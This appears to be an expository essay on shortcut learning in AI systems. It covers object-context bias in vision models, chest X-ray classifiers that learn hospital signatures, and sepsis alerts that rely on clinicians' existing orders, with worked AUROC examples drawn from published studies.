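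Newer networks have the same weakness. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes into 1,137 scenes and tested 35 models. They ranked the pairs by how far the pasted object was from the scene's original object in the internal representations of ten classifiers. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the most distant pairs than on the closest, and every model did worse. Given only the background, six representative models named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, choosing from a thousand classes.

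Some of these errors happen even though the network has found the object. Bersch and colleagues looked inside a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a grid of patches and combines them into one answer. In one group of errors, many patches indicated the right object but the final answer was wrong. The right class was among the network's top five in 98.7% of these cases. The researchers tried a rule that sometimes replaced the network's answer with its second choice, if the patches for that choice formed a compact cluster. This raised accuracy by 5.7 points. They tuned the rule on the same pictures they tested it on, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones.

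### Detectors that stop reporting objects

An image classifier has to give every picture a label, but an object detector, which draws boxes around objects and names them, can also miss an object. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested how often this happens when the background changes and the object does not.

They started from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with every object outlined. For the main test they took pictures containing one object, cut it out and placed it in photographs of other scenes. They blended the edges and matched the brightness, and they used only scenes in which no object was detectable beforehand. For each object they sampled scenes across 30 levels of compatibility, measured as follows:

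NPMI(object, scene) = log[P(object, scene) / (P(object) × P(scene))] / −log P(object, scene)

This quantity, normalised pointwise mutual information, is 1 if the object and the scene always occur together, 0 if they occur together as often as expected by chance, and −1 if they never occur together. The researchers estimated it from about 1.8 million scene photographs. Pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with a pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

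The five detectors cover the main designs. Faster R-CNN proposes regions and then classifies them, YOLO26M locates and classifies objects in one fast pass, and the other three are transformers. The usual score is average precision, which combines the share of reported boxes that are correct with the share of objects found. Here it is given relative to the score on the original pictures.

| Detector | Average precision (original = 1) | Missed objects | False detections | All detections |
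|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26M | 0.93 | +159% | −48% | −36% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.89 | +227% | −42% | −35% |
| D-FINE-L | 0.87 | +152% | −33% | −31% |
| Deformable DETR | 0.81 | +90% | −61% | −44% |
| RF-DETR-L | 0.78 | +184% | −53% | −43% |

Faster R-CNN ranks second by average precision, losing only 11%, but it misses more than three times as many objects as before. Deformable DETR does much worse on average precision but has the smallest rise in misses. The two measures diverge partly because false detections fall, which offsets some of the loss in average precision. Some of that fall comes from the test's design, since the new scenes contain no detectable objects that could trigger a false box. The percentage rises in misses are also relative to each detector's own starting level, so a detector that went from missing 4 objects in 100 to missing 13 would show a rise of 225%.

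Average scores on COCO-O, an older test that uses paintings, cartoons and other unusual images, also hide how much the detectors differ. All five lose almost exactly half of their average score on that test, but in ContextShift's overall comparison their misses rise by between 23.5% and 71.8%.

The worst part for a user is that the detectors can miss an object without producing even a low-confidence box. Zlotnikov and colleagues looked for boxes of any confidence around the objects. In the least compatible fifth of scenes, the share of objects with any such box fell by 22.5%, while the confidence of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the confidence threshold therefore brings back only some of the lost objects. A security system with this fault would fail silently, showing an empty scene and giving the person watching no low-confidence alert to check.

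Pasted objects may look odd for reasons unrelated to context, so the researchers repeated the analysis on unedited COCO photographs. They ranked 36,335 object-scene pairs by compatibility and divided them into fifths. Detectors missed 29 to 66% more objects in the least compatible fifth than in the middle one. This supports the main result, although in real photographs, objects in unusual places may also be smaller or more hidden.

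Surprisingly, detectors also had 8 to 23% more misses in the *most* compatible fifth than in the middle. Bersch and colleagues found no such dip, only a steady decline with distance. But they tested classifiers and used a distance taken from classifiers, while the first study tested detectors and ordered scenes by how often the objects occur in them. When Bersch and colleagues switched to distances based on word meanings, the shape of their curve also changed. The harm from badly mismatched scenes is well established, but the shape of the curve in between depends on how mismatch is measured.

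ContextShift also rotates, shrinks and moves objects within their own scenes. Rotation lowers average precision the most, to 57% of the original, but it changes how the object itself looks, so this result reveals little about the effect of context. Moving an object without changing its appearance lowers average precision by only about 6%.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and answer in words. They still link objects to the scenes where they usually appear, even though they train on far more varied pictures than ImageNet contains. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) gives one example in which GPT-5 overlooked a prominent train in a picture of an office, and another in which it reported a ball on a baseball field that had none.

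In a small test, Li and colleagues asked four models 50 yes-or-no questions about ordinary objects, and the models got 96 to 100% right. They then used the same pictures but asked about objects that were present but unusual for the scene, or typical of the scene but absent. The models got 56 to 60% right, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers attribute the whole drop to context because the pictures were the same, but the questions were about different objects, and a vehicle behind a baseball game may be harder to see than a bat.

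Their larger benchmark has 2,000 such questions and accounts for object size. GPT-5 got 79% right, and the best of the 18 models, Qwen3-VL-8B, got 80%. GPT-5 found 94% of the large objects present in an ordinary benchmark and 84% of those in this one. For small objects, the figures were 78% and 68%. A loss of around ten points is probably a fairer estimate of the effect than the forty-point loss in the small test. Even ten points may be somewhat high for GPT-5, because the researchers used GPT-5 to choose the objects, keeping those it rated as unlikely given a list of the scene's other contents. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

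In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) found a similar figure with a different method. They replaced an object in each photograph, such as the laptop on an office desk, with one that suited the scene to varying degrees, and asked models to name it. Accuracy was about 50% for replacements that suited the scene and 40% for those that did not. It was about 80% for the original objects, but most of that difference can't be due to the scene, since accuracy fell about 30 points even when the replacement suited it.

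Models differ in whether the background helps them. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), masking everything except the object raised LLaVA's accuracy from 62% to 71% but lowered InternVL's from 91% to 76%.

### What it costs to remove the context

In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) object to some researchers' view that any use of the background is a fault, and to calling correlations between objects and backgrounds "spurious". A bear whose facial markings are hidden, for example, may be identifiable only from its surroundings. They cite an experiment on part of ImageNet in which one classifier saw only the objects and another saw only the backgrounds. The background classifier correctly classified nearly 75% of the images that the object classifier got wrong.

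People use context in the same way. Merlo and colleagues review studies showing that viewers have more trouble with objects that don't fit a scene, and Xiao and colleagues note that the background may be necessary when an object is blurred. When the COOCo researchers added moderate noise to the object, models still named about half of the original objects correctly but almost none of the replacements. When they added noise to the scene instead, the models became more accurate on objects that didn't fit. When the object is unclear, a model guesses what usually belongs there, which is the best available answer unless the object is unusual for the scene.

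Developers must decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up for safety in unusual scenes. The evidence on the size of this loss is mixed. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, so that the background gave no clue to the object. The network gained 17.3 points on randomly mixed test pictures and lost some accuracy on the originals. Bersch and colleagues found that models lost 12 to 16 points when the object stood on a plain or noisy background. This drop somewhat overstates the value of context, because the models had not trained on such pictures.

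Other training methods seem to avoid this trade-off. *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) creates new combinations of objects and backgrounds in every round of training, and also varies the object's size and position. This raised the ordinary ImageNet accuracy of one vision transformer, whose training was otherwise simple, from 69.5% to 75.5%. Two models already trained with stronger variations did not improve, but they lost almost no accuracy. On tests with unusual images, gains reached 19 points. Because size and position also varied, not all of this is due to the backgrounds.

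Zlotnikov and colleagues had a similar result with the object detector YOLO. They added about 11,000 edited pictures to its training set, some with new backgrounds and others with rotated, resized or moved objects, which reduced misses on unedited photographs by 9 to 21%. The detector also reported 22 to 36% more objects overall, and this alone may explain part of the drop in misses. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions about unexpected objects, which raised its accuracy on their benchmark from 80% to 83%.

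Janouskova and colleagues describe a system that finds the object in a picture, then classifies the crop and the whole picture separately. It multiplies the confidence of each classification by a score for how clearly the system detects an object, and uses the classification with the higher product. They report that the crop alone does better than the whole picture in unusual scenes and worse in ordinary ones, and that the combination comes close to the better of the two in both.

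The choice of answer still depends on the classifiers' own confidence. The paper's example of a difficult picture is a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa. If the snow leads the whole-picture classifier to answer "snow leopard" with high confidence, that answer will override a low-confidence "cheetah" from the crop.

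## Chest X-ray classifiers that recognise the hospital

A chest X-ray carries traces of the hospital that produced it. Technicians put a metal marker in the corner of the image to tell left from right, and hospitals use different markers. Scanners, exposure settings and image compression also affect the pixels. If one hospital has far more pneumonia than another, a network that picks up these traces can predict pneumonia without using any information from the lungs.

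Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave the classic demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. As far as they knew, nobody had checked whether networks that read X-rays also worked at hospitals that had supplied none of the training images. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained one network to detect pneumonia and another to identify the hospital each X-ray came from.

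| Hospital system | X-rays | Share with pneumonia | Test images whose hospital the network named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH), Maryland | 112,120 | 1.2% | 99.95% |
| Mount Sinai, New York | 42,396 | 34.2% | 99.98% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% | 95.6% |

Covering the metal markers would not have solved the problem. Zech and colleagues divided each image in a sample from NIH into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

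### How sorting by hospital earns a high AUROC

Suppose a test set pools 1,000 images from a hospital where 34% of patients have pneumonia and 1,000 from one where 1% do. That makes 350 patients with pneumonia, 340 of them at the first hospital, and 1,650 without it, 990 of them at the second. A program ranks every patient at the first hospital above every patient at the second and knows nothing else. AUROC compares a random patient who has pneumonia with a random patient who does not, so there are three possible outcomes:

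| The pair | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia at the first hospital, no pneumonia at the second | 340/350 × 990/1,650 = 0.583 | Correct order |
| Both from the same hospital | 340/350 × 660/1,650 + 10/350 × 990/1,650 = 0.406 | Tie, counts as half |
| Pneumonia at the second hospital, no pneumonia at the first | 10/350 × 660/1,650 = 0.011 | Wrong order |

The AUROC is 0.583 + 0.406/2, or about 0.79. Within either hospital, the program gives everyone the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

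Zech and colleagues ran this calculation on their real test set from NIH and Mount Sinai, though only after outside reviewers had seen the analysis. Sorting by hospital gave an AUROC of 0.861. This is higher than in the invented example mainly because NIH supplied almost three-quarters of the test images, so more of the patients without pneumonia came from the hospital with the low rate. The network, which used the X-rays themselves, scored 0.931. Anyone who read only that figure would have credited the network with a lot of performance that could be achieved by knowing only the hospital.

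### What the network could do at each hospital

The next table gives the AUROC of three networks at each hospital separately.

| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The network did about as well in Indiana as at Mount Sinai, and better than at NIH, so the bottom row suggests that it didn't lose skill in Indiana. People usually summarise the study as a fall in AUROC from 0.931 on familiar hospitals to 0.815 in Indiana. That is accurate, but 0.931 is a pooled score that the network never reached at any single hospital. The pooled score was so high because about three-quarters of the pairs in it matched a patient from one hospital with a patient from the other, and those pairs are easy to rank.

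A doctor needs to distinguish between patients at the same hospital, which is harder than distinguishing between patients pooled from different hospitals. With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flagged 29% of the patients without pneumonia in the pooled test set. When the researchers set the threshold separately for each hospital, it wrongly flagged 55% of such patients at Mount Sinai and 77% at NIH.

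Each single-hospital network did significantly worse at the other's hospital than at its own, but neither did clearly worse in Indiana. Part of the apparent loss comes from the test images. The Mount Sinai network dropped from 0.802 at home to 0.717 at NIH, but even the network trained at NIH scored only 0.750 there, so most of that drop would have occurred even with training at NIH. Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases, too few to rule out a moderate loss or to show that training on both hospitals helped.

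To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on the two hospitals pooled | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
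| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, knowing the hospital did not help the network, and it did equally well at the training hospitals and in Indiana. As the rates moved apart in either direction, its score rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. The rise is beyond doubt, but the fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 cases. A fall would make sense, because a network that has learned to use a hospital's signature will still apply some prior when the signature is unfamiliar, and that prior has no connection to the patients in Indiana.

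### COVID-19 detectors with a different source for each answer

Two years later, many developers of COVID-19 detectors created the most extreme form of this problem. COVID-19 X-rays were scarce, so they took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. In the calculation above, this is equivalent to a prevalence of 100% at one hospital and 0% at the other, and sorting the images by source gives a perfect AUROC of 1.

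DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced the design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) to see what such networks learn. Their first dataset combined 408 positive images from an online collection, taken from journal figures and websites, with the 112,120 NIH images that Zech and colleagues had used. They expected fewer shortcuts in a second dataset because its positives and negatives both came from the Valencia region of Spain. But the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

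Networks trained on either dataset did almost perfectly on new images from the same sources and much worse on the other dataset. DeGrave and colleagues report that AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other, losing roughly half of its margin above the chance level of 0.5. Simpler networks had the same gap. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the journal figures might have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish images, many of which had been labelled positive from a laboratory test alone.

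The researchers then looked for the cues, first with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence the network's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows that journal authors had drawn on the images, the image edges and the diaphragm. Saliency maps can mislead, so the researchers tested the markers directly by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The swap raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 in the negative image from about one in a million to about one half. Swapping random patches of the same size had far less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the estimate sharply.

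The networks had probably also learned something about the disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate system to edit negative images until they resembled positive ones, that system changed the density of the lungs as well as the markers and borders. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

These detectors seem to have done little direct harm. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent because doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals had one such model, COVID-Net, possibly only for research.

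Better data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. Both shortcuts separated positives from negatives in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise every participating hospital to contribute both positive and negative cases. This prevents the worst case but isn't sufficient, because NIH and Mount Sinai both contributed both kinds and sorting by hospital still scored 0.861. The share of positive cases must also be similar at each hospital, a condition that *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*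 sets for datasets drawn from many imaging devices.

### Scanners and wards within one hospital

The same problem can arise when a network is trained and used at a single hospital, because hospitals have more than one scanner and do not assign patients to them at random. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used different manufacturers' machines, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues discovered this only when they went through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8% in the emergency department, so the difference between scanners was useful for predicting it.

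In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues measured how much of a classifier's performance can come from differences in how the hospital handled each case. They used 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. From the image alone, their models predicted the type of scanner with an AUROC of 1.00, whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority with 0.79, and fracture with 0.78. A model given only facts about the hospital's handling of the case, such as the scanner and the order's priority, predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89. Adding the image to those facts did not improve it.

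The researchers then matched each test X-ray with a fracture to one without that was as similar as possible on the listed factors, so that those factors no longer helped to predict whether a patient had a fracture.

| What the researchers matched | AUROC of the image model |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also the scanner and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

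The last score is indistinguishable from guessing. Matching for age and sex, which is as far as many studies go, would have revealed nothing.

This fracture detector was weak, however, and its design made differences between scanners easier to detect than fractures. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, ran it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and summarised the result in ten numbers. The scanner model predicted eight of those numbers better than any other variable did. Fine fracture lines were unlikely to survive this processing, and only 572 of the training images showed a fracture.

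Gale and colleagues had built a better detector in Adelaide, which first located the hip joint and then examined it at much higher resolution. It had about twice as many training images as the previous detector, and fractures were four times as common in them. Badgeley and colleagues matched its test patients in the same way, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99. They had fewer variables to match on in Adelaide, so some dependence could have gone unnoticed, but with a score that high, scanner differences can explain little of the detector's accuracy. As with the camera traps, cropping to the relevant part of the picture seems to help, although the two detectors differed in too many ways to attribute the improvement to cropping.

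### Shortcuts that travel

Testing a network on another hospital's images exposes its reliance on a signature peculiar to the first hospital, but not on a cue that both hospitals share. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, at new hospitals as well as those that supplied their training images. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, even the AUROC of 0.70 overstates how well the network reads the lungs.

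Classifiers can also rely on signs of treatment. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a finding by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that one network detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.940 in images with drains and 0.770 in images without. Patients without drains include those not yet diagnosed, for whom a detector would be most useful. Because hospitals everywhere use drains, such a network could pass a test on X-rays from other hospitals and still be of little use in an emergency department.

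### Do newer models still encode the hospital?

Many medical imaging systems now start from a foundation model, a large network that developers train on huge numbers of images, usually without labels, and then adapt to particular tasks. The best evidence on whether these models encode which hospital an image came from is in pathology, where they analyse microscope images of tissue. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, so the images contain traces of where they were made, much as X-rays do.

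*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models, all of which strongly encoded the medical centre. The centre was easier to predict from their internal representations than the type of cancer. This encoding also affected diagnoses. When classifiers built on these models misidentified the cancer, the errors were traceable to images of other cancers from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later comparison by Kömen and colleagues, in which none of the 20 models was fully robust, though models trained on more data tended to do better. Standardising stain colours and then correcting the representations did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres.

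Scaling up the same kind of training may not fix this. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) explains that training without labels rewards a model for capturing whatever recurs in the images, and a laboratory's staining recurs as reliably as the biology does.

Most recent evidence on chest X-rays comes from ordinary networks. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of four large public collections an X-ray came from, and it did so almost perfectly. They also trained seven kinds of network to detect disease on each collection, and found that performance dropped substantially on the other three. They compared only X-rays taken from a single view of the chest, so differences in view cannot explain the result.

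### Does removing the signature help?

Researchers have tried to remove the signature, with limited success. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, penalised a small network during training whenever a second network could use its internal features to identify which of two hospitals an image came from. After this training, a simple test could identify the hospital 85.0% of the time, compared with 98.9% before and 50% by guessing. Pneumonia detection on a third collection did not improve. The average AUROC over three runs fell from 0.780 to 0.724, but the runs varied so widely that the direction of the change is uncertain.

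The preceding step, training on unlabelled images from both hospitals, did help, raising the AUROC from 0.674 to 0.780. This is weaker evidence about new hospitals than it appears, because the third collection consists of NIH images with new labels, and NIH was one of the two training hospitals.

Success with brain scans has been similarly partial. *Scanner-agnostic MRI harmonization via SSIM-guided disentanglement* reports that converting MRI scans to a neutral style lowered the accuracy of identifying the scanner site from 92% to 61%. Other methods target particular shortcuts. The method in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) works well against artificial shortcuts planted in the images by the researchers, but these are easier to target because the researchers know exactly what they are. *RoentMod* (2025) describes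 a system that adds signs of disease to real X-rays, breaking up the usual combinations of findings. Training on the edited images largely corrected the targeted shortcuts and generally improved accuracy, but models trained on much larger groups of patients did better on collections from other hospitals.

Training on larger and more varied data has so far worked better than trying to erase the signature. One reason may be that erasing the signature can also erase evidence of disease. If patients at one hospital are sicker than those at another, a network that has to make the two hospitals' images indistinguishable must discard some of the signs of sickness. This approach cannot work when each hospital supplies only one class, as in the COVID-19 datasets, because the signature and the disease then coincide completely.

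Buyers often can't tell how far this applies to a product. Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, cite a review of 151 imaging products that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by November 2021. Only 34% had validation from several named institutions, and 5% reported which machines had produced the images. Vallée (2026), in *Toward universal representations of the living*, reports that radiology models usually lose 0.05 to 0.15 of AUROC when they move to outside data. Shortcuts don't account for all of that loss, since patients and labelling differ too.

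### When the hospital is worth knowing

One could reply that the hospital is useful evidence about whether a patient has pneumonia. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all of the Indiana patients were outpatients. An X-ray from Mount Sinai was therefore more likely to show pneumonia, and a radiologist who knew where it came from would be right to take that into account. Vallée argues more generally that differences in care can affect the course of a disease, so a model that ignores them may lose clinically meaningful information.

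The reply is correct about the patients, but part of the gap between the hospitals came from how the X-rays were labelled. Mount Sinai's labelling software counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the other two hospitals' labels were stricter. A network that recognised Mount Sinai was therefore partly predicting how radiologists' reports had been turned into labels.

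Even a real difference in disease rates between hospitals is of little use to a doctor who works at one of them. All the doctor's patients are at the same hospital, so knowing which hospital it is cannot help to decide which of them is ill. It can only set the starting probability. The re-weighting formula does that explicitly, using a rate that the hospital can measure and update, so the network does not need to infer the rate from a metal marker.

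The scanner or ward is a harder case because it varies between patients in the same hospital. Badgeley and colleagues accept that a system acting on its own can benefit from such information, but they worry about one that advises a doctor who already knows the ward. Suppose patients on a certain ward have three times the usual odds of pneumonia, and the network has tripled its estimate because it recognised the ward's scanner. A doctor who thinks the score reflects only the lungs will triple the odds again, to nine times the usual figure. In a simulation of this mistake, combining the image model's score with the patient's details as if the two were independent gave an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a model trained on both together, a small loss that the doctor has no way of noticing.

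I think most clinicians could agree that using information about the hospital is justified when it is a separate input that the doctor can see, it reflects the patients rather than the labelling, and somebody updates it.

A scanner signature learned by a network does not reliably meet any of these conditions. If Mount Sinai had moved its emergency department's machines to the wards, the network would have kept applying that department's lower rate to ward patients, and its output would not have shown the change.

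## Sepsis alerts that depend on what clinicians have already done

A doctor who suspects a serious infection usually orders a blood culture, a test that tries to grow bacteria from the patient's blood. The order appears in the hospital's electronic record long before the result does. Unlike a scanner's signature, which can reveal which ward a patient is on, the order reveals what a clinician suspects. A program that reads the record can therefore raise its estimate of infection because the doctor is worried, without having detected any sign of infection on its own.

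Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. Doctors order blood cultures for 36 of these 50, and for 95 of the other 950. A program that gives a high score to patients with an order and a low score to the rest has an AUROC of 0.81 and a PPV of 27%. Those would be good results for a sepsis model, but every alert would go to a team that had already ordered the test. Before doctors ordered any cultures, the program would give all 1,000 patients the same score.

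### How care leaves its mark on the record

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 common types of laboratory test and all 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in one year, and found that the timing of a test can predict whether the patient survives. A 2024 review, *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, explains that staff usually draw blood early in the morning so that the results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. A test at another hour suggests that someone was worried about the patient. According to the review, the time at which a test is ordered sometimes predicts death better than the result does.

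The review also describes how researchers can mistake a hospital's routine for biology. Researchers first attributed an apparent daily rhythm in critically ill patients' glucose levels to the body clock, but at least part of the pattern arose because staff took more samples from sicker patients.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, give a general account of the problem. A record contains observations rather than the disease itself, and clinicians decide which observations to make and when. Those decisions depend on the patient's condition, but also on the team, the equipment, the local routine and financial incentives. A powerful model can learn from whether a test was ordered, which doctor ordered it and whether it took place at a weekend. Because habits differ between hospitals and change over time, what the model has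 learned may not hold at another hospital, or at the same one a few years later.

One example is a 1997 model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Patients who also had asthma were more likely to survive, because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. The model's prediction was correct for patients who received the usual treatment. But its developers wanted to know which patients could safely go home, and the low risk for patients with asthma depended on their staying in the hospital.

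A related fault is *label leakage*. The label is the answer a model learns to predict, and it leaks when the training data include clues to it that would not be available, or would no longer be useful, when the model makes its prediction. Antibiotics given for sepsis are an obvious example. Lasko and colleagues describe a subtler one, in which developers cut off the records of sepsis patients when sepsis begins but keep everyone else's until discharge. Events that typically happen shortly before discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, then identify the patients without sepsis.

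An order placed before sepsis begins is harder to classify. The order is already in the record, so using it to predict sepsis breaks no rule of prediction, but the alert comes too late for the doctor to learn anything from it.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic Systems sells record-keeping software to hospitals. Its chief executive has said it serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. The software can include the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

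Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from the patient's record, including antibiotics, and converts the total into a risk. Epic developed it with data from three healthcare organisations and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on almost 40,000 stays at their own hospital, counting only scores from before the onset of sepsis, and got 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports Singh's explanation of the gap. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, the model had learned to predict when clinicians would recognise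 sepsis, and it could not learn from the cases they missed. Singh added that Epic's analysis used a different definition and was not wrong.

At an alert threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis.

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. It said the researchers' threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

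The reply about thresholds is fair for the alert figures. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, though it would also have missed more cases. But AUROC takes every threshold into account, so no choice of threshold could have raised the 0.63. The 183 patients are also less impressive as a share of the study's sepsis cases, since they make up only 7% of about 2,540. The researchers had reported that the model picked up only 7% of sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed, so both sides seem to be describing the same patients, with the 7% being a share of all cases.

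### Removing the clinicians' suspicion

The Michigan result did not show how much of the 0.63 depended on what clinicians had already done. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They took the highest score in each stay up to a cut-off time, then repeated this with two progressively earlier cut-offs. The last two columns of the table use the hospital's alert threshold of 6.

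| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row includes scores from after sepsis had set in, when the record already showed organ failure and treatment. A high score at that point describes the patient's current condition and doesn't predict sepsis. The middle row excludes those scores, as researchers usually do when they test such models.

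It still includes the period when clinicians suspect sepsis but the patient has not yet met the formal criteria. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had already ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which measures a chemical that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. American hospitals have a reason to act early because a national quality measure rewards prompt treatment. The bottom row shows the results without anything after the first of these orders. The AUROC there is no better than chance, and the PPV of 5% equals the share of patients who had sepsis, so random alerts would have been right about as often.

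The drop in AUROC depended on which order the researchers used as the cut-off. Counting only scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, while using the order for fluids lowered it only to 0.61. Doctors tend to order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, which would explain why that cut-off lowered the AUROC most.

However, an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data, which would hurt any model. The typical sepsis patient had 22 orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To check for this, Kamran and colleagues divided the sepsis patients into fifths by the number of orders available. In every fifth, the model did worse before treatment than before the criteria were met, though the gap narrowed as orders increased. They also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic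 details and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 with the earlier cut-off.

A model that could not see orders dropped 9 points, compared with 15 for Epic's. On this rough comparison, more than half of Epic's loss could come from predicting earlier with less data, and the rest from its reliance on orders. The researchers also attribute the loss to both causes.

The evaluation method may have lowered the AUROCs. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while half of the other patients stayed for at least 86 hours, and a longer stay gives the model more chances to produce a high score. This could be why the final AUROC, 0.47, was slightly below chance. This possible bias does not make the model useful as an early warning, but 0.47 is better read as "no detectable skill before treatment" than as an exact measurement.

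### Version 1 at other hospitals

The alerts also came late in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. Of the 2,253 sepsis patients who triggered an alert, half were flagged only after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Another 3,180 sepsis patients never triggered an alert.

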